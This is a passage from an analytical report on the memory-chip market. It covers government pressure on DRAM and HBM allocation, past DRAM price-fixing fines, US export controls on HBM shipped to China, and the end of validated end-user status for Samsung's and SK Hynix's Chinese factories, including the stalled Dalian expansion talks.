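The nine industry associations asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries in writing to intervene. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who was worried about carmakers, also urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bring up domestic demand in his dealings with Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung.

CSIS describes letters and proposals but no government order that moved chips from one buyer to another. Allocation did not visibly change afterwards either. Phone makers' quotas were still tight in the fourth quarter, and prices were still rising. A government order would have been difficult to enforce. The Defense Production Act lets the president put some purchase orders ahead of others for national defence, but American factories make less than 2 per cent of even Micron's memory. The government's tariff threats have been about where memory makers build rather than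 whom they supply.

Washington has probably affected prices more by restricting the alternatives to the big three. Apple asked to use Chinese memory in some products, and one proposal would limit those products to the Chinese market. CXMT and YMTC are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military, and YMTC is also on the Entity List. The Pentagon removed both from its list in February 2026, then put them back without explaining why. These restrictions make it riskier for American companies to buy Chinese memory, which leaves them more dependent on the big three. It is unclear how much the restrictions raise prices, because CXMT had little spare capacity.

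South Korea's government has tried to broker deals. The heads of Samsung and SK accompanied President Lee Jae Myung to San Francisco in July 2026, where they announced planned cooperation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom. Lee's chief policy adviser, Kim Yong-beom, said that technology companies were rushing to secure a reliable supply of Korean memory. The companies would have had good reason to make such deals without the president, so the trip is weak evidence that the government changed who gets the chips.

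### Price-fixing

Competition authorities have had more success punishing memory makers for how they set prices. Between 2004 and 2006, four DRAM makers agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing the prices they charged Dell, Apple, IBM and other computer companies from 1999 to 2002. Their fines came to $729 million, and several executives went to prison. In May 2010 the European Commission fined nine firms a total of €331 million for a cartel that ran from 1998 to 2002. Micron had taken part but cooperated with the American and European authorities, and neither fined it.

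| Firm | Home | US fine and year of plea agreement | EU fine, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | $300 million, 2005 | €145.7 million |
| Hynix | South Korea | $185 million, 2005 | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | Germany | $160 million, 2004 | €56.7 million |
| Elpida | Japan | $84 million, 2006 | €8.5 million, jointly with NEC and Hitachi |
| Micron | United States | None | None |

The remaining European fines went to NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi of Japan and Nanya of Taiwan.

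The United States and the European Commission could both punish foreign DRAM makers because those firms sold chips in their markets. All four firms that the United States fined were foreign, as were all those that the Commission fined except Infineon. Akimitsu's claim that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers of the AI supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands is therefore wrong about jurisdiction over DRAM makers.

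China has also used merger review to influence a foreign memory maker's prices and output. In December 2021, its competition regulator approved SK Hynix's purchase of Intel's NAND business, including the Dalian factory, on the condition that SK Hynix limit the prices of certain data centre drives in China and expand their production for five years.

Akimitsu argues more convincingly that a competition authority cannot create a second supplier where only one exists. The DRAM fines did not bring in any new makers, and the industry kept shrinking. Fines of that size would also be trivial today. Samsung's chip division earned about $80 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which it would earn $300 million in about eight hours. European law now allows much larger fines, up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

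### Restraint without an agreement

US competition law forbids companies to agree on prices or output, but a company may decide on its own to hold back production because it expects to earn more that way. In 2018, American buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had agreed to limit the growth of DRAM supply in 2016 and 2017. The buyers pointed to the companies' similar supply decisions at about the same time and to executives' public remarks about supply. A court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2022 because the companies could plausibly have made those decisions independently.

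A large market share alone can make it profitable to restrain output. If, as assumed earlier, a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by 0.3 per cent, the price has to fall by about 3.3 per cent for buyers to take extra output equal to 1 per cent of the market. A firm with 30 per cent of the market that adds this output loses about as much on the chips it already sells as it earns on the new ones, even if the new ones cost nothing to make. A firm with 8 per cent loses only about a quarter as much on its existing sales, so it expands. Restraint therefore became more profitable when the industry shrank from a dozen or more makers to three large ones, without rivals having to talk to each other.

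This reasoning has a limit, because a firm that holds back may lose customers to a rival for years. The makers have competed during the shortage. Samsung took HBM share from SK Hynix, and the two priced their chips differently in the second quarter of 2026. But all three makers favoured AI customers, introduced five-year contracts and opposed government intervention. Each had good reasons of its own to do so, and lobbying a government is generally legal even when competitors do it together. To win a case over the present shortage, buyers would need evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the companies' sales managers, because high prices and similar decisions would not be enough.

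## How US export law reaches Korean memory makers

The United States could punish Korean firms for fixing DRAM prices because they had sold the chips to American customers. It also claims authority over HBM that Korean firms make in Korea and sell to Chinese companies, because the Korean factories rely partly on American machines and software.

### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it American policy to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" and harm national security. It also allows restrictions that serve foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turns this policy into detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

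BIS can change the rules quickly and without a vote in Congress. It released the HBM ban on 2 December 2024, and the ban took effect that day, although companies had until 31 December to comply. The public could comment only afterwards. In January, BIS (2025) amended and clarified the rule and gave people until March to comment.

The regulations include a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code and usually a technical description. A listed product can still be exported, but some combinations of destination, buyer and use require a government licence. The regulations apply only to products within American jurisdiction, so an exporter must first check whether they cover its product, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains.

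US export law applies to Korean-made HBM through the foreign direct product rules. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the regulations can cover a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if a "major component" of the factory that made it is such a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. One essential machine based on American technology can therefore bring a chip under American law, even if every other machine in the factory is Korean, Dutch or Japanese.

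BIS wrote a version of this rule for advanced computing chips in October 2022 and added HBM to it in December 2024.

### One shipment from Korea

Suppose a Korean company agrees to sell 10,000 HBM3E stacks from a factory in Korea to a company in Shanghai that designs AI processors.

The seller must first classify the product. BIS's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Bandwidth density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* gives a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second for a Micron stack of the same generation as the Korean one. If the Korean stack is as fast and covers 110 square millimetres (an assumed area), its density is 1,200 ÷ 110, or about 10.9, more than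 five times the threshold.

BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, which it set high enough to exclude ordinary DRAM. It used bandwidth density because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. Two half-sized stacks with half the bandwidth each have the same density as one full-sized stack. Memory above the threshold counts whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard for HBM.

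The seller then has to consider how it made the stacks. Using the etching machines that Applied Materials and Lam Research sell for HBM is probably enough to bring the stacks under American law. BIS says such tools are so common that companies can presume at least one was used to make any integrated circuit. BIS wrote this about the chips inside factory equipment, but there is little reason to think memory plants are different.

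China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under a US arms embargo. HBM needs a licence to go to any of these countries or to Macau. It also needs one to go anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, so the Shanghai company can't avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing now applies to shipments to any country. However, some shipments that fall under the US regulations don't need a licence, such as an HBM stack sent from Korea to Taiwan for an Nvidia accelerator.

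If the seller applies for a licence, BIS's decision depends mostly on where the buyer is headquartered. BIS presumes it will refuse if the buyer or its parent is based in China, and approve if the buyer is, for example, an American company with a packaging plant in China. It would almost certainly refuse this application.

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* can remove the need for a licence, but only for stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3. At the assumed area, that limit is 363 gigabytes per second, less than a third of HBM3E's bandwidth. HBM2, which Samsung was mass-producing in 2016, would qualify by this rough calculation, at 256 gigabytes per second.

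Even for old memory, the exception has strict conditions:

- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, such as South Korea.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, without a distributor.
- The stacks must go straight to the packaging site, which cannot be in a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips.
- The finished chip must normally be too weak to fall under the controls on AI processors.

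A packaging company from the United States or a partner country must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the right designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks before passing the chips on.

The table shows how small changes to the shipment affect the result. It covers only the HBM rule, not the further restrictions a buyer on the Entity List could face.

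| Shipment from a Korean factory | Licence needed? | BIS's presumption |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E to a Chinese designer in Shanghai | Yes | Refusal |
| HBM3E to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Refusal |
| HBM3E to an American company's packaging plant in China | Yes | Approval |
| HBM2 to a Chinese designer | No, if the exception applies | – |
| HBM3E to Taiwan for an Nvidia accelerator | No | – |
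| Ordinary DDR5 to a Chinese PC maker | No | – |

BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, to give companies time to adjust. It covers some HBM sent to China for assembly into consumer electronics, or into AI hardware for customers outside China and other restricted destinations.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS described HBM as necessary for advanced AI models and supercomputers. It argued that these could serve military and intelligence purposes, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist in mass surveillance. Large AI models, for example, can quickly condense a lot of information into a few points that an army could act on.

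BIS also wanted to slow China's attempts to build its own advanced AI chips. A ban would do this because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. BIS connected this industrial aim to security by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, which is meant to turn civilian advances into military ones, and the Communist Party's goal of a world-class military by 2049.

BIS doesn't have to trace the many steps from a memory stack to a weapon for each sale. A Chinese company that wants HBM for a shopping website's servers needs a licence, just as a weapons laboratory does.

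### Memory inside a processor

The ban applies to HBM only when it is a separate part. If a stack is packaged with a processor and the package's main function is processing, BIS applies its processor rules instead. The base die at the bottom of an HBM stack doesn't count as a processor because it serves as a control interface. That distinction may become harder to draw as memory makers move more functions into the base die.

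The processor rules depend mainly on computing performance, but memory bandwidth now matters too. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a later rule under which BIS considers some exports of processors from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a processor must have limited computing performance and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A qualifying processor could therefore have at most five memory stacks that each provide 1,200 gigabytes per second.

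BIS may therefore let a Chinese company buy five HBM3E stacks inside an American processor but refuse to let it buy one stack for its own processor. This makes more sense as a way to hold back Chinese chip designers than as a way to keep fast memory away from the Chinese military.

### The controls on tools

A ban on finished stacks would soon lose much of its effect if China could make its own, so BIS restricted chipmaking tools at the same time. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List.

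Some of these controls apply to particular steps in making HBM. One covers machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between dies. It applies to machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. BIS chose these numbers to cover mass production of advanced packages but not older processes. Another control covers machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the vias.

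BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which helps determine which Chinese factories American suppliers can sell to without a licence. The old definition was based on the size of the circuit features, with a limit of 18 nanometres. A factory could stay outside it while fitting more memory into the same area by making the cells more compact or stacking dies. The new definition covers DRAM with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of the whole stack or package. A single SK Hynix HBM3 die holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the density limit, but a stack of two holds 0.32 and exceeds it.

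Chinese companies had also been buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. BIS responded with two more foreign direct product rules, one for especially sensitive tools going anywhere in China and another for a broader range of tools going to 16 organisations on the Entity List. Either rule can cover a foreign machine just because it contains a chip that an American tool helped make. BIS presumes this of any chip, so the rules could apply to almost any modern machine. AI Frontiers concludes that they effectively capture the entire supply chain outside China.

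BIS then exempted much of what it had covered. Companies in some allied countries can generally export these tools without an American licence, unless they have a Chinese parent. AI Frontiers names Japan and the Netherlands among the exempt countries. BIS justified the exemption by saying that these governments belong to international export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have their own authority to restrict the tools.

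According to AI Frontiers, Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell older immersion lithography machines to China, although Washington might want those sales restricted. Chinese chipmakers can use these machines to print more advanced circuits by exposing a layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects.

BIS did not give allied countries' memory makers a similar exemption from the HBM ban. South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership alone doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Japan and the Netherlands already had their own controls on advanced chipmaking tools, which Washington could rely on.

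### Why Korean companies comply

The ban closed off a market that had provided a fifth of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024. But Wang also reports an estimate that Chinese AI chips accounted for only 1 per cent of the HBM used worldwide that year. Both numbers can be right if Chinese companies were stockpiling most of what they bought. Nearly all the other HBM used that year went into chips from American companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD. A Korean maker that defied the ban to keep its Chinese customers would put much larger sales at risk. During a shortage, it can also easily sell the same stacks to someone else.

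A company that defies the ban could also lose its supply of American machines, spare parts and software. BIS can put it on the Entity List, and the December 2024 rule made clear that the list's licence requirement covers the software keys that customers need to keep using some programs and machines. If BIS lists a company that has already bought a program legally, the supplier needs a licence to renew the key. A listing could therefore disrupt a factory well before it needed a new machine.

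Fines are a weaker threat to companies of this size. The Export Control Reform Act caps the civil penalty for a violation at $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For $1 billion of illegal sales, the maximum would be about $2 billion. SK Hynix earned that much in operating profit roughly every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Individuals, however, can be imprisoned for up to 20 years for a wilful violation. BIS has used its powers over foreign-made goods before. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence.

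Washington can also threaten access to the American market. In its November rule on AI processors, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS said it would consider restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion. It would also consider adding foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List and imposing temporary export bans on them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's new control on data centres leaves out HBM, but Washington could make the same threats over memory.

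Complying therefore costs Samsung and SK Hynix much less than refusing, which meets Clayton and colleagues' condition for a threat to work. Micron has to comply anyway because it is American. All three HBM makers thus follow US rules on sales to China, so grouping them by whose rules they follow gives an HHI of 10,000, the maximum.

### What weakens the threat

Washington's most powerful threat is to cut SK Hynix off from American tools and parts, but carrying it out would seriously harm American interests. SK Hynix earns half of the world's HBM revenue. If the cutoff reduced its output by a fifth, the world would lose about a tenth of its HBM, and most of the buyers who went short would be American. Micron could not fill the gap, since it has less than a fifth of the market and little spare capacity. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have good reason to lobby against the cutoff, as one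 would expect from Frieden's argument about linkage.

BIS has milder options, such as imposing a fine or refusing tools for a single factory. SK Hynix's plant in Dalian makes NAND, so withholding tools from it doesn't directly reduce the supply of HBM. Even there, the United States stood to lose investment. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reported in November that the restrictions were putting at risk Solidigm's plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York. Solidigm later dropped those plans, according to Reuters.

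BIS is also a small agency. In February 2026 AI Frontiers called its enforcement "heavily resource-constrained" and urged Congress to grant the president's request for $303 million, a 60 per cent increase. That implies an existing budget of about $190 million for controls on all kinds of products, which is what SK Hynix made in operating profit about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

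With so few resources, BIS has to rely on exporters to check their own customers. The December 2024 rule listed eight new warning signs. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips, and another is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List. An exporter that sees a warning sign has to resolve it before shipping, and it can break the law by shipping when it has reason to know of a forbidden use.

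The HBM exception relies on companies in the same way. The exporter has to investigate when the packaged chips it gets back contain over 1 per cent more or fewer stacks than it sent out. If it can't explain the difference, it has 60 days to report it to BIS. BIS expected about ten such reports a year. A Korean exporter has a strong reason to avoid an obvious violation, but it also profits from each sale and may know little about what happens to its products after they leave the first buyer.

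Some banned memory still reaches China. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that the research firm SemiAnalysis considered an earlier breach contained, but Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reported in November that HBM from South Korea was still arriving illicitly. Diversion weakens the ban, but it is probably a poor substitute for the large, predictable deliveries a major processor maker needs.

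### Which decisions Washington controls

Of the five decisions, the one American export law influences most is who may buy, but the law can only exclude buyers. BIS can stop a Korean company from selling an HBM stack to a designer in Shanghai, but the HBM rule gives it no power over whether Nvidia or Google gets the stack instead. Even if BIS lifted the ban, Chinese companies would get HBM only if a maker chose to sell to them during a shortage.

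Washington also strongly influences which generation of memory China gets. The exception lets Chinese customers buy roughly HBM2, and the tool controls make it harder for Chinese factories to produce anything newer. The controls don't restrict tools for factories in South Korea, where the memory makers and Nvidia largely decide when to move to the next generation.

Memory makers and their customers still set prices. Excluding Chinese buyers should reduce prices for everyone else, but Chinese AI chips used so little HBM in 2024 that the effect was probably small.

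The firms also decide how much memory to make and where to build, except in China. Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories there and need the US government's permission to equip them with American machines.

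## Validated end-user status and annual licences for factories in China

Until the end of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix could equip their Chinese factories with American machines without anyone applying for a licence, because BIS had approved the sites as validated end users. The companies now need annual licences, which do not cover machines for expanding or upgrading the factories.

### Approving a site instead of a supplier

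An export licence normally covers one supplier's sales to a customer. A chip factory buys machines, spare parts, software and technical help from many suppliers, and each needs its own licence to send anything controlled. Validated end-user (VEU) status replaces these licences with a single review of the factory. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) explains that suppliers can then ship eligible items to the factory under a general authorisation.

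The End-User Review Committee runs the programme. Its members come from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments and sometimes other agencies. The committee decides which companies qualify, which items they may receive, and at which facilities. The items vary by company and can include software and technology as well as machines, but not anything the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

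Under the export regulations, the committee considers a candidate's past use of controlled goods, its compliance with American export rules and its ties to other companies. The company must promise to keep records, let American officials inspect the approved site, and use the goods only there unless BIS allows otherwise. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company but can remove one by a majority vote.

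When a factory has validated end-user (VEU) status, the US government can still inspect it or end the arrangement, but it gives up the chance to refuse a particular machine.

### From 2007 to the revocation

BIS created the programme in June 2007. One of the first companies it approved was SMIC, the Chinese foundry, which the United States put on the Entity List thirteen years later. After SMIC, BIS approved Samsung's factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi.

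The status became far more valuable in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of American equipment to advanced chip factories in China. A NAND factory counted as advanced if it made chips with at least 128 layers of memory cells. Washington first gave foreign-owned factories a temporary waiver. In 2023 it expanded their VEU status to cover most American goods, software and technology for making chips. Nam notes that this effectively let SK Hynix bring in American equipment indefinitely.

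BIS announced the end of this arrangement on 29 August 2025 and published the rule on 2 September. The rule took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. It removed three names from the list: Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), which SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC's factory in Nanjing also lost its status. BIS did not invite public comment first, and the government classed the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review.

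BIS said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), that it intended to license the companies to operate their existing factories in China, but not "to expand capacity or upgrade technology".

| Arrangement | Period | What the Korean factories could receive | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary waiver | 2022–23 | Equipment that the new controls would have blocked | One year |
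| Expanded VEU status | 2023–25 | Most American goods, software and technology for making chips | None |
| Annual licence | From 2026 | Certain equipment in limited quantities, for existing operations | One year |

A factory that can run but not upgrade will gradually become uncompetitive. Suppose other NAND makers cut their cost per bit by 15 per cent a year (an invented rate) while a frozen factory's cost stays the same. After five years, the frozen factory's cost per bit would be 2.25 times theirs. It might still make money in a shortage, but it would be among the first to lose money in a glut. A chip expert quoted by 권 makes a similar point about the Korean plants, which don't make the newest products but need continual upgrades to bring their costs down.

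### A thousand applications

BIS estimated that the revocation would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year, or more than one per working day for each of the three sites. It allowed 29.7 minutes for each application, or 495 hours a year in total, which is about three months' work for one person.

That covers only the time it takes to fill in the forms. It leaves out the wait for an answer and, more importantly, the effect of not knowing what the answer will be. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on new machines that would bring in $300 million a year for five years. If it could count on keeping the factory supplied, it would gain $500 million, ignoring interest. Now suppose that each year after the first there is a 10 per cent chance that BIS won't renew the licence, which would end the income for good. The expected gain falls to about $230 million. With a 20 per cent chance,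 it is almost zero. The company might then decide not to invest, even if BIS would have renewed the licence every year.

Companies can also lose sales while they wait for a licence. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid 2026) describes a survey by the US-China Business Council in which many American companies reported long delays in getting licences for China. Of these companies, 82 per cent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council's members want to sell to China and the survey covered several industries, so it is weak evidence about chip tools. But a toolmaker supplying a Korean factory in China now has to apply to the same department for a licence.

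BIS may receive fewer applications than it expected, because each annual licence covers many shipments. But the factory has to work out a year in advance which machines and parts it will need, and the quantity limits leave it less room for mistakes.

### What the Chinese factories make

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. Press estimates from before the revocation put Xi'an at about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND output, but that share may have changed. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. TrendForce expects China to have 30 to 35 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM capacity and 35 to 40 per cent of its NAND capacity in 2026.

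| Factory | Owner | Product | Share of owner's capacity or output | Rough share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 40%, older estimate | 11% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | 35–40% | 7–8% |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 30–35% | 9–10% |

The last column is a rough calculation. The NAND figures are each factory's share multiplied by its owner's share of world revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The DRAM figures use the wafer capacities that Wang and colleagues expect for the four largest makers at the end of the year. Those capacities imply that Wuxi can process around 180,000 to 210,000 wafers a month, more than half as many as CXMT.

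The annual licences affect nearly a fifth of the world's NAND and perhaps a tenth of its DRAM. They don't directly affect HBM, because Samsung and SK Hynix make it in South Korea. SK Hynix opened its M15X plant in Cheongju early to make more HBM, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025). In January 2026 the company decided to spend about 19 trillion won on a packaging plant in the same city for products such as HBM, Edaily reports. Its packaging plant in Chongqing, China, handles NAND.

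This gives Washington less power over HBM than the size of the Chinese factories suggests. If it cut off supplies to Wuxi, SK Hynix would lose ordinary DRAM production, but its Korean lines would still make HBM. The company might even move some Korean wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM to serve its contract customers, which would leave Nvidia with less HBM. Washington could still threaten the Chinese factories to get something it wanted in Korea, as in Clayton and colleagues' joint threats. But American companies buy a lot of the memory that would leave the market if Washington carried out the threat.

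### The licences for 2026 and 2027

BIS issued a licence for Dalian in December 2025, shortly before the VEU status ended. The licence covered 2026 and limited how much equipment suppliers could send, according to 권. Samsung's Chinese factory moved to annual licences at the same time.

The companies had to negotiate again for 2027. AsiaOne reported in November that SK Hynix and the Commerce Department were discussing a licence for the equipment needed to keep Dalian running, separately from the company's request to fill the empty cleanroom. In early December, neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had its 2027 permits, according to 권. BIS also issued the 2026 licence at the last minute, so the delay doesn't prove that it intends to refuse.

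Congress might tighten the rules for other factories but not for these. A defence bill drafted in the House in December 2026 would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls on chipmaking tools for China up to American levels. It exempts existing factories owned and run by companies based outside China and other countries of concern. But the Korean companies would still need their annual licences, and officials could disagree about whether an empty cleanroom is part of an existing factory, as they already were over Dalian.

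### What counts as expansion

SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to pay Intel $9 billion for its NAND business, and it took over the Dalian factory shortly before the American export controls of October 2022. In May 2022 it began building a second plant, Mod B, on the site, but stopped because memory prices had collapsed. According to the South China Morning Post, it also denied a report that it was considering selling the factory.

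By 2026 NAND was scarce again. TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026) reports that the existing Dalian plant is the only one in the world that makes Solidigm's 192-layer memory, which goes into data centre drives, and that Solidigm was selling every drive it made. Filling Mod B's partly empty cleanroom would add about 50,000 wafers a month to the existing plant's 100,000, according to TrendForce. If the estimates above are right, that would raise world NAND output by 3 or 4 per cent.

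SK Hynix nevertheless told Reuters that "no capacity expansion is being sought" for Mod B, which it said was completed in 2023. ChinaTechNews.com's *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that it was installing equipment with US government authorisation. These statements are consistent only if "capacity" means floor space, because filling an empty room with machines increases the number of wafers a factory can process.

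It is also unclear when the floor space was ready. According to the August *Seoul Economic Daily* report that TrendForce relied on, Solidigm resumed investment and finished the building in the first half of 2026. A month earlier, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Revives Dalian Plant 2 Expansion in 2H26* (2026) cited another Korean outlet, News Tomato, which described the building as unfinished. SK Hynix may have finished the shell in 2023 and the interior in 2026. If so, the claim that it was only using space it already had is weaker than it sounds.

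The company's plans were also a problem under the second half of BIS's policy, which forbids upgrades. News Tomato reported that Mod B would make V8 NAND, a newer generation. AsiaOne's sources said the company needed to develop more sophisticated NAND in China as well as make more of it. The table compares the possible changes.

| Change at Dalian | More floor space? | More wafers? | Newer generation? |
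|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out machines with the same model | No | No | No |
| Filling Mod B to make 192-layer NAND | No | Yes | No |
| Filling Mod B to make V8 NAND | No | Yes | Yes |
| Converting the existing plant to newer NAND | No | Probably not | Yes |

BIS's stated policy clearly allows only the first. Under SK Hynix's definition, the second would also be allowed, but the third would still be an upgrade. A newer generation usually stores more data on each wafer, so even the last change would increase the amount of memory made in China.

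### The offer of a factory in New York

The Trump administration was pressing SK Hynix to manufacture more in the United States, so Solidigm's plan for two NAND plants in New York gave SK Hynix something to offer in return for the Dalian licences. The investment would start at about $45 billion and could reach $100 billion.

In late August, Solidigm's co-chief executive Richard Chin and other executives met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS. One of AsiaOne's sources said the officials seemed excited about the factory and eager to find a solution. But in late October, after almost ten meetings, Kessler was still holding to BIS's policy against expansion and upgrades, although the Commerce Department had not formally refused a licence.

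Besides Commerce's approval, SK Hynix would have needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on outbound investment before it could buy the tools, presumably because Solidigm is an American company. Treasury officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought nothing would happen without approval from the White House.

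SK Hynix seems to have wanted Dalian and been willing to build in New York to get it. The company's explanation, that it needed Dalian's revenue to help pay for New York, is only partly convincing. Its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than the whole cost of the two plants. It had other uses for the money and had just shelved the Solidigm listing, but it could probably have found $45 billion if it had badly wanted a factory in New York.

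Delay hurt the company more than the department. Each month without an answer made the New York plan less attractive, because a federal tax credit for chip factories was due to expire at the end of 2026. NAND prices then fell in November. On 3 December, New York officials learned that Solidigm was withdrawing, and the company gave up its option to lease the land. Anthony Picente, executive of the county chosen for the plants, said that Solidigm couldn't get everything in place to commit "to this site, or to any site, at this time", according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). He mentioned both the licences and the tax credit. Solidigm, still without the licences for Mod B, said it was looking at sites around the world.

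### Commercial harm and equal treatment

Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that two US goals conflict. Washington wants foreign companies to build chip factories in the United States, and it wants to keep advanced chipmaking technology out of China. Pursuing both risks imposing heavy commercial costs on the companies whose cooperation it needs. South Korean chipmakers have more to lose than most because their factories in China are especially large.

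Chinese state media have made the same complaint. The *Global Times* urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, saying Washington was leaving South Korea to bear much of the cost. Lee points out that Beijing has an interest in dividing Seoul from Washington but thinks the criticism still deserves an answer. Samsung and SK Hynix have said little in public, and the expert quoted by 권 thinks the South Korean government should speak for them.

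BIS mainly argues that the old system was unfair to American companies. No American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege, so ending it put the Korean companies "on par with their competitors". Kessler said such loopholes put American companies at a disadvantage.

This is correct as a point about licensing, but it matters less in memory than it sounds. Micron, the only large American memory maker, has no factory making memory wafers in China, so it wasn't applying for licences that Samsung didn't need. Micron still competes with the Korean companies for customers, and it gains if a large part of their capacity falls behind. YMTC gains too, because it is already catching up with SK Hynix in NAND and can sell to the customers that Dalian can't supply, although American controls also restrict its access to tools.

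Equal treatment also doesn't explain why BIS refuses upgrades, since it could have required licences from everyone and then granted them freely. The stronger argument for refusing is that a tool SK Hynix installs in Dalian is likely to stay in China even if the company leaves. A Chinese buyer would need American permission to take it over, but Washington would find that requirement hard to enforce. In 2026 there were reports that SK Hynix might sell a stake in its Chongqing packaging plant, with Chinese funds among the possible buyers, though the company has since said it has no such plan.

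### Command or exchange

On one reading of the dispute, Washington gives orders and SK Hynix obeys. BIS withdrew the VEU status without asking for comments, limited the equipment for 2026, and kept the cleanroom partly empty just by not answering. SK Hynix couldn't turn to a rival supplier because the factory already runs on American machines.

But a government that could simply command SK Hynix would have got its factory without all those meetings. On the other reading, each side had something the other wanted and they failed to agree on a trade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that filling Mod B would be worth $10 billion to SK Hynix, and that building NAND plants in New York would cost it $6 billion more than building them in Korea. The company would gain $4 billion from doing both, so it would agree. If falling NAND prices reduced the value of Mod B to $5 billion, it would lose $1 billion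 by agreeing and would walk away, even if Commerce were ready to approve the licences. Washington makes a similar comparison between the benefits of an American factory and the harm from more advanced chipmaking in China, so a deal requires both sides to gain.

This makes it hard to say who ended the talks, but the timing offers some evidence. When they began in August, NAND prices were rising, and as late as October Walt Coon of the research firm TechInsights expected the market to stay tight for the next few years. Washington could have made a deal then but didn't. By December the market had turned, and SK Hynix might have dropped the plan even with the licences. By delaying, the United States therefore probably missed its best chance of getting the factory, though a factory started in the autumn could also have been delayed or cancelled later.

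SK Hynix was able to refuse because it had other places to build. It had already announced a roughly $50 billion NAND plant in South Korea and was in talks with Intel about leasing part of a factory in Ohio. The Dalian dispute also put only future profits at risk. A threat to withhold the 2027 licence for the existing plant would be much more serious, because without the licence SK Hynix would gradually lose more than a third of its NAND capacity.

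Washington has not publicly made that threat, and carrying it out would disrupt the supply of drives to AI data centres, because Solidigm has no factory besides Dalian that makes the same memory. The command reading fits the empty cleanroom, which Washington could keep empty with little short-term harm to American buyers, better than it fits the running factory, where Washington also has something to lose.

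## Tariffs, subsidies and the powers of Seoul, Beijing and Tokyo

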